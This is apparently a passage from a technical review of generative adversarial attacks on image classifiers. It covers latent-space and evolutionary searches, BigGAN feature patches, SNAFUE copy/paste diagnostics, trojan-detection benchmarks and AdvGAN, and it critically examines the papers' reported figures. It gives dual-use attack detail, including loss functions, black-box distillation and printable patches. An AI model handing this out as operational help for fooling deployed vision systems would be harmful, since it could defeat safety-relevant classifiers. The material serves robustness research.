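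Song and colleagues don't report any experiments that remove the terms one at a time, but they did turn off the third term in every MNIST attack by setting $\lambda_2$ to zero. The auxiliary classifier helped train the generator but wasn't used in those searches, and people still saw the intended digit in about 85% of the images. The attack can therefore work without the third term on simple digits. How much the term helps on harder images is unknown.

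After 100 to 500 gradient steps, depending on the experiment, the attack checks the target model's prediction. If it isn't the target class, the attack discards the code and starts again from a new $z^0$. An untargeted attack replaces $y_t$ with whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability.

### Adding pixel noise

The noise-augmented attack gets slightly beyond the generator's range by adding a small trainable change to each pixel:

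$$x = g(z, y_s) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)$$

The variable $\tau$ has the same shape as the image, and the search updates $z$ and $\tau$ together. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$.

This makes the attack a mixture of a latent search and a pixel attack. An ordinary pixel attack is a special case where the "generator" is a numbered list of test images, the code is a fixed index into that list, and $\lambda_2$ is zero. Only the noise is then left to optimise, much as in PGD.

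Song and colleagues set $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$ to 0.03 for colour images and 0.3 for MNIST. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.3 is almost a third of the way from black to white, so the MNIST noise is not very small.

### What people saw

Song and colleagues used three datasets: MNIST, the house-number photographs of SVHN, and CelebA faces labelled by gender. They chose these because crowd workers can label digits and gender more reliably than the small, blurry objects in datasets such as CIFAR-10. Workers could also choose "N/A" if an image looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. The majority label of five workers was correct for 99.6% of real MNIST digits. All five workers agreed on only about half of the adversarial images.

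The targeted attacks aimed at adversarially trained classifiers, with 100 images for each pair of intended and target classes.

| Dataset | PGD success rate | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD rate is the share of test images for which a small, untargeted pixel change fools the classifier. The latent-search attack restarts until it finds an image that fools the classifier, so its rates are the share of those images that show the intended class. Song and colleagues warn that the columns aren't directly comparable, but mention only the different limits and goals of the attacks. They don't report how many starts failed. If only one start in ten had fooled the MNIST classifier, the rate would still be 85.2%.

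The latent-search rates therefore measure how often the images are valid, and are a poor measure of how hard the target model is to fool. They show that the search can produce many valid adversarial examples, even against models that resist PGD, but each image needs its own search. AT-GAN, which trains the generator instead, later compared its results with those of this attack.

Song and colleagues also tested realism by showing people a real image and a synthetic one and asking which was synthetic. For comparison, they raised PGD's pixel limit until it fooled two certified MNIST classifiers about as often as their own images passed the human check. People picked out PGD's images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for the generated ones. The generated digits therefore looked more natural than the heavily perturbed ones, but people could still usually spot them, since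 guessing would give 50%.

Most of the errors did not transfer to undefended models. An undefended network with the same architecture as the attacked MNIST model correctly classified 95.1% of the human-confirmed images, and an undefended ResNet correctly classified 92.7%. With pixel noise added, these accuracies fell to 78.3% and 73.8%, so the noise accounts for much of the transfer.

Song and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to attribute the error to the target model when it disagrees with the generator. A classifier takes many pixels as input, whereas a generator takes only a few numbers. For a random linear map, they prove an upper bound on the average change in each output that grows with the number of inputs. They infer that a small input change is more likely to disrupt the classifier than the generator. But an upper bound doesn't show that the classifier's output changes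 more, and trained networks are not random linear maps. The supposed 1s that people mostly rejected are a counterexample from their own results.

### Why a certificate does not cover these images

Some defences come with a mathematical proof of robustness, called a certificate. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the certificate guarantees that the classifier $f$ satisfies $f(x + \delta) = y$ for every perturbation $\delta$ that changes no pixel's value by more than a set limit. A classifier by Kolter and Wong has such a certificate for 94.2% of MNIST test images with a limit of 0.1, so no pixel attack within that limit can fool it on more than 5.8% of them.

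Song and colleagues generated 1,000 untargeted images per digit that fooled this classifier, and people saw the intended digit in 88.8% of them. The certificate still holds, because it covers only small changes to particular images. If a stroke in a new 7 lies one pixel further left than in a certified 7, some pixels along its edge change from black to white, which is a change of almost 1.0, about ten times the limit.

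Calculating a new certificate for the generated image would not help either, because the classifier might assign the same wrong label to every image within 0.1 of the new 7.

### Evolution guided by the discriminator

Clare and Correia (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples through Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks*, leave the target model out of the search completely. Their method, GLASSE, uses a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of codes and repeatedly selects, combines and randomly alters them. Selection favours codes with high fitness, here

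$$1 - |\mathcal{L}_D(G(z)) - 0.5|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the loss of the GAN's own discriminator on the generated image. Clare and Correia chose a loss of 0.5 to find images on the border between real and fake. If this is the same cross-entropy loss used to train the GAN, it means that the discriminator gives the right answer a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61.

For each MNIST digit, GLASSE evolves 100 codes over 40 generations. A separate classifier then labels the images. An image counts as a potential adversarial example if its discriminator loss is within 0.01 of 0.5 and the classifier assigns more than 50% probability to a wrong digit. Each run over all ten digits produced 40,000 images, of which 616 on average met both conditions.

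Clare and Correia then tested these images on two more MNIST classifiers. The first misclassified 82.0% of them on average, which is the paper's headline figure. The second, trained with a defensive procedure called distillation, misclassified 83.5%. The 82% is therefore a transfer rate among images that had already fooled another classifier. Only about 505 of the 40,000 images, or 1.3%, passed the filter and also fooled the first of these two classifiers.

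Even those 505 may not all be classifier errors, because Clare and Correia did not have people label them. They acknowledge that some images in the pool were noise or showed the wrong digit, but argue that such images were rare because a two-dimensional map placed the pool within the clusters of real digits. The map can't rule out wrong labels, though, because an image meant to be a "0" but showing a 6 would also land inside a real cluster. Three classifiers would all correctly label that image a 6, so the high transfer rate might partly reflect the generator's mistakes.

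The mutation settings make bad images more likely. In each generation, about a tenth of a code's 128 numbers receive random noise with a standard deviation of 3. A fresh Gaussian code has an expected squared length of 128, and one round of mutation adds about 115. Codes can therefore quickly leave the region where the generator works well, and only selection on the discriminator's loss counteracts this. The number of misclassified images rose over the generations, but some of that increase may have come from worse image quality.

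### Putting the target model in the fitness function

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, use the target model's class probabilities to guide the search. Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the two highest probabilities and $p_k$ the probability of the intended class. They compare two fitness functions:

$$F_1 = 1 - p_{(1)}, \qquad F_2 = 1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}) + 1 - p_k$$

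One generation of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Decode every code in the population, asking the generator for class $k$ each time.
2. Query the target model on each image and compute the code's fitness.
3. Draw three codes at random and make the fittest a parent. Repeat to get more parents.
4. With a probability of 0.75 on MNIST or 0.9 on CIFAR-10, cut two parents at the same two places and swap the middle sections.
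5. Mutate the offspring with probability 0.1 by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.
6. Compare parents with offspring and keep the fittest for the next generation.

The search ran 30 times per class, for 400 generations each time, with a population of 50 for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10. With $F_2$, the target model misclassified 35% of all MNIST images and 75% of all CIFAR-10 images produced during the search. With $F_1$, the figures were 24% and 58%. The MNIST results varied widely by digit. With $F_2$, the model misclassified about 72% of the images requested as 3s, but only 1% of those requested as 9s.

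These are percentages of images, many of which are probably similar because the search keeps successful codes and derives new ones from them. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many different weaknesses the search found.

The fitness functions also favour ambiguous pictures. Under $F_2$, a clear 3 that the target model classifies as a 9 with high confidence scores about 1. A drawing halfway between a 3 and a 9 scores 1.5 if the model splits its probability evenly between the two, even though that is a sensible output for such a drawing. An even split between two wrong classes scores the maximum of 2.

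Nesmachnow and Toutouh say the images must have high visual quality, show a class that people can recognise, and be varied. Neither fitness function includes any of these requirements. They say that all the generated images met the first two, but describe no procedure for labelling the millions of images.

They also compare the algorithm with a local search that repeatedly alters a single code and restarts when it gets stuck. With the same number of evaluations, the evolutionary search found 28% more misclassified images on MNIST and 36% more on CIFAR-10. (The paper gives 22% and 27% because it divides by the larger count.) Most of the success therefore doesn't depend on having a population. Their comparison with GLASSE is unreliable because they credit it with success rates of 25–30% on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Clare and Correia tested GLASSE only on MNIST.

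A similar search with human labels gives reason to doubt that every image was recognisable. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, start from a generated image that the target model classifies correctly and evolve 25 variations of its code. Their fitness is the probability of the intended class minus the highest probability of any other class, so it becomes negative exactly when the model errs. The search keeps codes within the range seen during the generator's training and stops at the first error. Two people then judged each image. An image counted as valid if both assigned it some class from the dataset, whether or not it was the intended one. With the larger of two mutation sizes, the GAN results were:

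| Task | Misclassified images | Valid | Valid and showing the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| SVHN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 99 | 86 | 44 |

On CIFAR-10, people confirmed only 5 of 69 apparent errors. Nesmachnow and Toutouh used a different generator, which may be better, but it would have to be far better for all of its images to be recognisable. More of the ImageNet images were valid, probably because they came from BigGAN, a much larger network.

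Song and colleagues' rate of 85% on MNIST is much higher than Maryam and colleagues' 44%. This may be partly because Song and colleagues' search penalizes distance from the starting code, while Maryam and colleagues' search doubles its mutation size whenever progress stalls. Maryam and colleagues' human test was also stricter, because a single disagreement excluded an image.

### Access, queries and variety

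Gradient search needs the target model's parameters, while the evolutionary searches of Nesmachnow and Toutouh and of Maryam and colleagues need only its class probabilities. If the model returned only labels, their fitness functions would give the search almost no guidance. Evolution can still be useful with labels alone if it optimises something else, as in *EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024), which uses an evolution strategy to find small perturbations, though not in a generator's latent space.

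A gradient step gives a direction for every coordinate of the code at once, so one search takes at most 500 evaluations of the target model, plus any used in failed starts. Maryam and colleagues' search took 107 generations on average for an MNIST digit, or about 2,700 queries. For CIFAR-10, it took 26 generations, or about 640 queries. These figures come from different target models, so comparisons between them are only rough.

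*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) runs several black-box searches on the same generators and target models, and provides the best recent evidence on how many queries such searches need and how varied their results are. NES (natural evolution strategies) is evolutionary, but it estimates a gradient from random probes instead of breeding a population of codes. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient, and BayesOpt fits a statistical model to past queries to choose the next one. The paper's own method, ATLAS, also fits a statistical model, but uses it to map whole regions of adversarial codes, dividing its queries between the regions' predicted edges and their interiors.

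Each method had 650 queries for each of 20 pairs of intended and target classes. These are the results against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Method | Pairs with a success | Mean queries to first success | Mean successful images | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 100% | 83 | 203 | 0.57 |
| NES | 95% | 121 | 283 | 0.52 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 47 | 306 | 0.24 |
| BayesOpt | 100% | 44 | stops at 1 | – |
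| Random codes | 85% | 96 | 11 | 0.87 |

Spacing is the average distance from each successful code to its nearest neighbour, divided by the average distance between all pairs, so a low value means tight clusters. SignHunter found the most successful codes, but they were heavily clustered. NES's codes were more evenly spaced but covered a smaller area, with an average distance between pairs of 1.24, compared with 1.88 for ATLAS and 3.00 for SignHunter. An attacker who needs one error quickly would do better with BayesOpt or SignHunter, while a developer who wants a broad sample of failures has more reason to use ATLAS.

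The random codes provide a baseline that the earlier evolutionary studies lack. Decoding 650 random codes produced at least one targeted success for 85% of the class pairs, even though the classifier had been trained to resist pixel attacks. Success means only that the classifier chose the target class, and the true class was assumed to be the one requested from the generator. Maryam and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results suggest that some of these images would fail a human check.

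None of these studies directly compares how varied the images from white-box gradient search and evolutionary search are. In principle, Song and colleagues' method should produce more variety, because each image comes from a new random start and has to stay near it. Members of an evolving population share ancestors and tend to become more alike unless the fitness function rewards differences.

A varied set of failures can also reveal a shared feature. When Gibson and colleagues searched for stingrays that an ImageNet classifier labels as great white sharks, every image they found showed open ocean. This suggests that the classifier relies more on the background than on the animal's shape.

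## Changing the generator's inner layers to make adversarial features

Gibson and colleagues noticed the open ocean behind their stingrays only after the search finished. An attacker can also look for such an adversarial feature directly, by training one visible pattern or object that makes the target model err in many images. Casper and colleagues (2021, published at NeurIPS 2022) do this by changing activations inside a generator. A person then describes the feature, and the researchers test the description by pasting photos of real objects that match it into other images.

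Their generator is BigGAN, which makes pictures of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet photo dataset. Their main target model is a ResNet50, and they have white-box access to it.

Each inner layer of BigGAN outputs a grid with many numbers, or channels, at each position. Changing part of this grid mostly affects the matching part of the picture, whereas changing the latent code affects the whole picture. The later layers still turn a change to the grid into shapes and textures. An inner layer also holds far more numbers than the code does, and most combinations of those numbers can't be produced by any code. The attack can therefore reach images that a code search cannot. Some of these images are unrealistic, so the attack needs extra loss terms to discourage them.

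### Where the feature goes

In a patch attack, the generator produces a square picture, and the attacker inserts it into a natural photograph. The patch covers one sixteenth of the photograph, and the rest is unchanged.

In a region attack, the attacker picks a random square block of grid positions in an inner layer of the generator, replaces the activations there in every channel, and runs the remaining layers as usual. The block covers an eighth of the layer and stays in the same place throughout training. Because the later layers process the new and old activations together, the resulting adversarial feature can blend into the scene.

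A generalized patch is cut from the image that a region attack produces. The attacker compares the images before and after the attack, smooths the differences and keeps the 10% of pixels that changed most. The patch can have any shape, and the attacker can paste it anywhere in another image.

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing a quarter of the channels at every position, which altered textures across the whole image. They found it hard to make such a change work on images of every class. Patch attacks were generally the most successful.

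### One feature for many images

The attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ of the generator's activations that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,T,\,l}\left[-\log f(y_t \mid A(x,\delta,T,l)) + L_{\text{reg}}(A(x,\delta,T,l))\right]$$

$A$ builds the adversarial image from a source image $x$, a transformation $T$ and a position $l$. The logarithm is the targeted loss that Song and colleagues use, with $f$ as the target model and $y_t$ as the target class. $L_{\text{reg}}$ contains the terms that control what the feature looks like.

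The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over randomly drawn images, transformations and positions, so the same $\delta$ has to work across all of them. Averaging over source images stops the attack from depending on the details of one photograph. The images can come from every class, which gives a universal attack, or from one class, such as bees. Averaging over positions lets the patch work wherever it is placed. A region attack has a fixed position, so it doesn't average over positions. For patches, the transformations are colour changes, blur, noise, rotation and changes of perspective, which simulate the effects of printing and photographing a patch.

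### The disguise terms

An attack that only raises the probability of "fly" could do so by drawing a fly, which would reveal nothing unexpected about the model. Casper and colleagues want a feature that a person can describe and that looks like something other than the target class. They call such an attack disguised, although its purpose is to inform the person looking at it. With $P(a)$ for the patch cut out of the adversarial image $a$ and enlarged, the full regulariser is

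$$L_{\text{reg}}(a) = \lambda_1\,TV(a) + \lambda_2\,L_D(P(a)) + \lambda_3\,H(c(P(a))) + \lambda_4 \log c(y_t \mid P(a))$$

The total variation $TV$ measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Penalising it discourages the fine-grained noise of ordinary pixel attacks. All the attacks, disguised or not, include this term.

The discriminator term $L_D$ falls as BigGAN's own discriminator rates the patch as more realistic. The discriminator's weights stay fixed during the attack.

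The entropy $H$ measures how widely an auxiliary classifier $c$ spreads its probability over the classes. It is 6.9 when the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 classes and 0 when it is all on one class. Minimising $H$ favours a patch that clearly looks like one class, but doesn't specify which. The optimisation can therefore produce a crane or a strawberry, whichever fools the target model most easily, whereas Song and colleagues' attack fixes the intended class in advance.

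The last term penalises resemblance to the target class. It falls by $4.6\lambda_4$ when the auxiliary classifier's probability for that class drops from 1% to 0.01%, and by the same amount for each further hundredfold drop. The weight $\lambda_4$ needs to be chosen carefully because the term has no lower limit, so the optimisation can keep reducing it long after the patch has stopped looking like the target class.

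Casper and colleagues use adversarially trained classifiers for the entropy term and the target-class penalty, which made the patches easier to interpret. But these classifiers receive the patch enlarged and on its own, while the target model receives a scene in which the patch is small. One patch targeting the pufferfish class looked like a crane at full size but had a pufferfish's colours and patterning. Casper and colleagues suggest that shrinking it may hide the crane and make the pufferfish more visible. They accept that the more a patch resembles its target, the less adversarial it arguably is.

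*NatADiff* (2025), a diffusion-model attack, does the opposite and deliberately mixes features of the target class into the image, based on the idea that classifiers often err because they rely too heavily on contextual cues. This approach suits an attacker who wants realistic mistakes, but a developer then has to separate misleading context from actual parts of the target object.

### Which terms helped

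Casper and colleagues compared their full patch attack with six reduced versions. Four each lacked one component: the generator, the discriminator term, the entropy term or the target-class penalty. Another kept the generator but dropped all three disguise terms. The last dropped both the generator and the disguise terms, which left an ordinary pixel-level patch. Everything else stayed the same, including the total-variation term and the starting image.

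For each of the seven versions, they attacked random target classes until they had 250 disguised patches, which the target model did not assign to the target class when given the patch alone. For each patch, they then averaged the target model's confidence in the target class over 100 source images. The pixel-level version was the weakest attack and had the third-lowest rate of successful disguise. Some of the other versions caused more confident errors but produced disguised patches less often.

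Natural photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size, gave a mean confidence of only 0.0024, and crops from the centre of such photographs gave 0.0018. A successful patch is therefore much more effective than an ordinary small picture of the target, although it may still work by exaggerating some of the target's features.

As a proxy for realism, Casper and colleagues measured how confidently another classifier, Inception-v3, labelled each patch, rather than asking people to rate the patches. The full attack and the version without the discriminator term scored highest on this measure, so that term made little difference to the score. But the entropy term already optimises something similar, how confidently a classifier recognises the patch. The measure could therefore favour versions that include the entropy term even if people found their patches no more realistic.

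This discriminator may not help much. BigGAN's discriminator scores an image together with a class label, and it was trained on single labels, but Casper and colleagues gave it an even mixture of all the labels. Its weights are also fixed, which makes it easier to fool, so some later attacks train the discriminator during the attack.

### Printed patches

To test whether the patches work in the physical world, Casper and colleagues made 100 new ones with all the terms and printed the ten with the highest mean confidence. They photographed each patch beside each of nine objects, including a banana, a toaster and a backpack, which the target model recognised correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. Confidence can't fall below zero, so a spread this large suggests that many photographs gave low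 values and others gave high ones.

The 90 photographs aren't independent, because the same ten patches and nine objects recur. The patches were also the best ten of 100, so a typical patch would probably do worse. Still, the mean was more than half of what the patches achieved digitally, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

Some patches made against a group of seven other networks also transferred to the ResNet50. Many of the 64 patches failed, but a sizable fraction gave a mean target-class confidence above 0.1.

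### A bee, a traffic light and a fly

A person who can describe a patch may still be wrong about why it works, because the patch could also contain a faint pattern that nobody notices. Casper and colleagues test for this with copy/paste attacks, which paste one natural image into another. The pasted image has not been optimised, so it can't contain a hidden pattern put there by the attack.

In one case, they trained patches to make the target model classify photographs of bees as flies. The patches contained coloured circles, which suggested the hypothesis that the model would mistake a bee for a fly if the image also contained colourful balls. To test this, they pasted a traffic light, a natural object with coloured circles, into a photograph of a bee. The model's classification changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

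The effect depends on what is already in the picture. When Casper and colleagues instead trained features to turn traffic lights into flies, the features looked different. They followed up by combining traffic lights with bees, but did not claim that the resulting images were necessarily adversarial. Their later work on automation lists this attack as unsuccessful.

They also tried feature visualization, which generates an image that maximizes a class's output. Its images for "fly" gave little hint of traffic lights, probably because feature visualization shows what is typical of flies, while the attack searches for whatever makes the classifier mistake a bee for a fly.

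Casper and colleagues made many of the choices in these tests by hand. They chose the pairs of classes, looked through the generated features for motifs that resembled real objects, and tried up to ten natural images for each attack, except with the traffic-light source, where they set no such limit. They displayed the six of 50 source images in which confidence in the target class rose most. The published examples prove that such failures exist, but we can't use them to estimate how often a person's first guess would be right.

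The features that led to the traffic light also came from the basic attack, which does not use the disguise terms, so these tests provide no evidence that the terms help people find real weaknesses.

### Training on the perturbed images

In an appendix, Casper and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to resist their adversarial features. They chose five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, and built a set of 1,024 images for each pair and type of attack. Each set had equal numbers of images from the two classes, and half of the images contained an adversarial perturbation. They then trained the network to tell the two classes apart.

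Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average, with gains of 60 points for patches, 32 for regions and 33 for changed channels. These figures probably cover only the perturbed images, because patch training added 63 points for lions and tigers. Half of that set was clean, so a network that already classified clean images correctly could gain at most 50 points on the whole set.

The training therefore helps against the kind of feature it uses. Casper and colleagues don't report attacking the retrained networks again, and a new attack might have found different features that still worked.

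### Automating the copy/paste test

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replace the person who looks for matching objects with a search through a large image collection. Their method is SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings), and it works as follows:

1. Train synthetic patches for a source class and a target class with BigGAN, and keep the best ten.
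2. Run these patches and 265,457 candidate images through the target model, and record the activations of its second-to-last layer for each.
3. Find the 300 candidates whose activations are most similar to those of any synthetic patch, leaving out images for which the target class is among the model's ten likeliest answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 images of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target class most.

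Before comparing activations, SNAFUE multiplies activation $j$ of the synthetic patches by $\max(0,\, 1 - \sigma_j/\mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are its mean and standard deviation over the ten patches. This focuses the search on what the patches have in common, because it barely changes activations that are similar in all ten and removes those whose standard deviation exceeds their mean. SNAFUE also gives more weight to more successful patches.

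SNAFUE keeps the penalty for resembling the target class but drops the discriminator and entropy terms. Realism matters less because SNAFUE uses the synthetic patches only to guide its search for natural images.

The method found working natural patches for all nine copy/paste attacks previously published for ImageNet. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that a ResNet18 most often confused it with. Many of the resulting attacks are easy to describe. For example, adding a cat to an image of an envelope makes the network classify it as a carton, and adding young children to an image of a bicycle built for two makes the network classify it as a tricycle.

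Of the 50,000 natural patches from this search, 6.9% worked on at least half of the source images. As a control, the researchers pasted in pieces of target-class photographs, with the same amount of screening, and 10.4% of those worked. SNAFUE's patches thus came fairly close to matching pieces of the target itself, even though the method had filtered out images that the model associated with the target. The filter was imperfect, though, and when the goal was to make the model mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, SNAFUE sometimes chose pictures of African elephants.

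Unrelated classes were much harder. The researchers tried to make ten kinds of clothing look like ten traffic-related objects, because clothing often appears with people and a car's vision system must not miss a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the source images, although the synthetic patches usually did. Either the image collection lacked the right objects, or the synthetic patches relied on something natural objects lack. The second possibility is a reason not to trust an untested description of a synthetic patch.

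### Can people find a planted flaw?

A developer who finds a surprising feature can't easily know what else the search missed. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting known flaws, called trojans. They altered a small part of a ResNet50's training data so that each of twelve triggers caused a specific wrong answer. Four triggers were patches inserted into images, such as a smiley emoji that made the model answer "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as jaguar fur. The other four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork that made the model answer "cicada".

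The researchers then showed people pictures from one of nine methods and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Each method had its own 100 participants. SNAFUE and the two versions of the feature attack were the best single methods, but no method helped people pick the right trigger more than half the time, and none reliably revealed the style triggers. Showing people pictures from all nine methods gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin.

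SNAFUE may have had an advantage in the benchmark. The 2022 paper lists four trojan triggers among its candidate images, and the benchmark reports the same number of candidates, 265,457. If the two collections were identical, SNAFUE could have returned some of the triggers it was supposed to help people discover.

A competition in 2024 extended the benchmark with four more natural-object trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report the guesses:

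| Method | What it produces | Secret triggers found (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Natural image patches | 1 |
| Prototype Generation | Images optimised pixel by pixel | 3 |
| FEUD | Estimated triggers redrawn by a diffusion model | 3 |
| TextCAVs | Lists of words | 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a fine-tuned BigGAN | 4 |

RFLA-Gen2 also beat the previous best score of 49% on the original human test. It trains the generator's weights instead of changing its activations, but keeps a penalty for resembling the target class. SNAFUE's misses show why this resemblance is a problem. When the target class was "punching bag" and the real trigger was a potted plant, SNAFUE wrongly identified the trigger as boxing gloves, which any network might associate with punching bags.

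*TextCAVs* (2024) uses words instead of generated images. It translates each word into a direction in the target model's activation space and measures how sensitive a class is to that direction. Its automated version looks for words that affect the trojaned network but not a clean one, and RFLA-Gen2 makes a similar comparison. A developer looking for a naturally occurring flaw usually has no clean copy to compare with. Trojans also tend to be unusually strong associations, as Casper, Li and colleagues point out, so success on the benchmark may overstate how well these methods would find ordinary flaws.

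### Changing one attribute at a time

More recent methods automate more of the reasoning that led from coloured circles to a traffic light. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that guesses which visual attributes a model relies on, tests the guess and revises it if the model doesn't behave as predicted. Another approach is to study the target model's internal features without a generator. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) finds features that respond to misleading cues, such as graffiti for the class "freight car", and removes them so that the model relies less on those cues.

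*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, the recent method most similar to the BigGAN attack. Detect uses StyleGAN2, which has 9,088 style channels, many of which control one visible attribute, such as glasses or skin colour. It uses gradients to find the channels that most affect the target model and changes them one at a time by a fixed amount. If the model's score for a class drops sharply, a vision-language model compares the original and changed images and classifies the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task. For a classifier that detects glasses, removing the glasses is relevant, but changing the eyebrows is not.

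This makes the cause of an error easier to identify than in a patch attack, where the whole patch changes at once. But the channels don't separate attributes perfectly. A channel that adds glasses may also alter the shading or eyebrows nearby, and Detect treats these side effects as part of the relevant change. Detect also flags an irrelevant attribute when the model's score changes enough, even if the answer stays correct, so not every flagged attribute is an adversarial feature.

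Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers that recognised glasses, a ResNet50 with 99.70% accuracy and a Vision Transformer with 99.17%. The ResNet50 tended to rely on local cues that often accompany glasses, while the transformer relied more on global features such as the surroundings. Test accuracy would not have revealed this difference. But the architectures may not be the cause, because the researchers had retrained the whole ResNet50 and only the final layers of the transformer.

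Detect needs a generator that covers the target model's subject matter. Chen and colleagues adapted existing StyleGAN2 models for faces, dogs and cars, using a few thousand images for each. A generator of faces can only vary what appears in pictures of faces, but BigGAN covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so Casper and colleagues could use it to combine a bee with a traffic light.

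## Training a generator to produce adversarial examples

Training a generator's weights for the attack costs time once, and each new adversarial example then takes a single forward pass instead of a search. Whether this saves time depends on how many examples the attacker needs. If training takes time $T$, one search takes $t_s$ and one forward pass takes $t_g$, training pays off once the number of examples exceeds

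$$n = \frac{T}{t_s - t_g}$$

*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that making 1,000 MNIST examples takes 0.2 seconds with its trained generator, 1.8 seconds with PGD and at least 2.5 minutes with Song and colleagues' latent search. If training took an hour (an assumed figure), the generator would save time overall after about 24,000 examples compared with the latent search, and after 2.25 million compared with PGD. Adversarial training can use that many examples, but the generator would have to keep learning as the target model changed.

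### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN. Its generator takes a real image $x$ instead of a latent code and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. The adversarial example is $x + G(x)$. The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

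The attack term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the average of $\max(\max_{i \ne t} f_i - f_t,\, 0)$, where $f_i$ is the target model's score for class $i$ on the perturbed image and $t$ is the target class. For each image, this quantity is positive while any other class scores higher than the target class, and zero otherwise. Once it reaches zero, only the other two loss terms influence the image, unless another class overtakes the target class.

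The GAN term comes from a discriminator that compares perturbed images with clean ones of the original class. This term discourages visible patterns that clean images lack.

The size term is the average of $\max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)$. A perturbation adds to this term only if its length exceeds $c$, a limit that the attacker chooses. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues also cap the change to any one pixel at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST and at 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10.

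Xiao and colleagues call the setting semi-whitebox because the generator needs white-box access to the target model during training but no access afterwards. *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) lists AdvGAN's success rates against undefended models as 97.9% on an MNIST network and 94.7% and 99.3% on two CIFAR-10 networks.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked Inception-v3 with 100 ImageNet-style photographs, giving each a random target class, and succeeded every time. They showed crowd workers each original beside its adversarial version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the adversarial version in 49.4% of 500 choices, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, no pixel had changed by more than 0.01, so the images would probably have passed this test even without the discriminator.

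### Attacking a copy of a black-box model

If the attacker can't get the target model's gradients, AdvGAN trains the generator against a copy of the model instead. The attacker makes this copy by distillation, which means training a new network to reproduce the target model's outputs, and has full access to the result.

In static distillation, the attacker queries the target model only on ordinary images. The copy may then agree with the target on those images but not on perturbed ones, and the generator will exploit any weakness that the copy has, whether or not the target shares it. Dynamic distillation corrects the copy as training proceeds, by repeating two steps:

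1. Hold the copy fixed and update the generator and discriminator against it.
2. Query the target model on the newly perturbed images, and train the copy to match its answers on these and on the ordinary images.

The second method was much more successful:

| Target model | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
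| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

Xiao and colleagues gave the copy the architecture of model C, which probably explains why static distillation did best against that model. The generator learns only from the copy's gradients, so its images still have to transfer from the copy to the target, although Xiao and colleagues say that their black-box attack doesn't depend on transfer. Dynamic distillation makes transfer more likely by correcting the copy on the images that the generator produces, but it requires a new batch of queries in every round of training.

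### What the defended rates measure

AdvGAN did far worse against adversarially trained models, with success rates of 5.6% to 18.7% on MNIST and 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. It still beat both the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and a slower optimisation-based attack in 14 of 15 comparisons.

Xiao and colleagues made these images against the undefended version of each network and then tested them on the defended version. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. They are weak evidence of how well a generator trained against the defended model itself would do.

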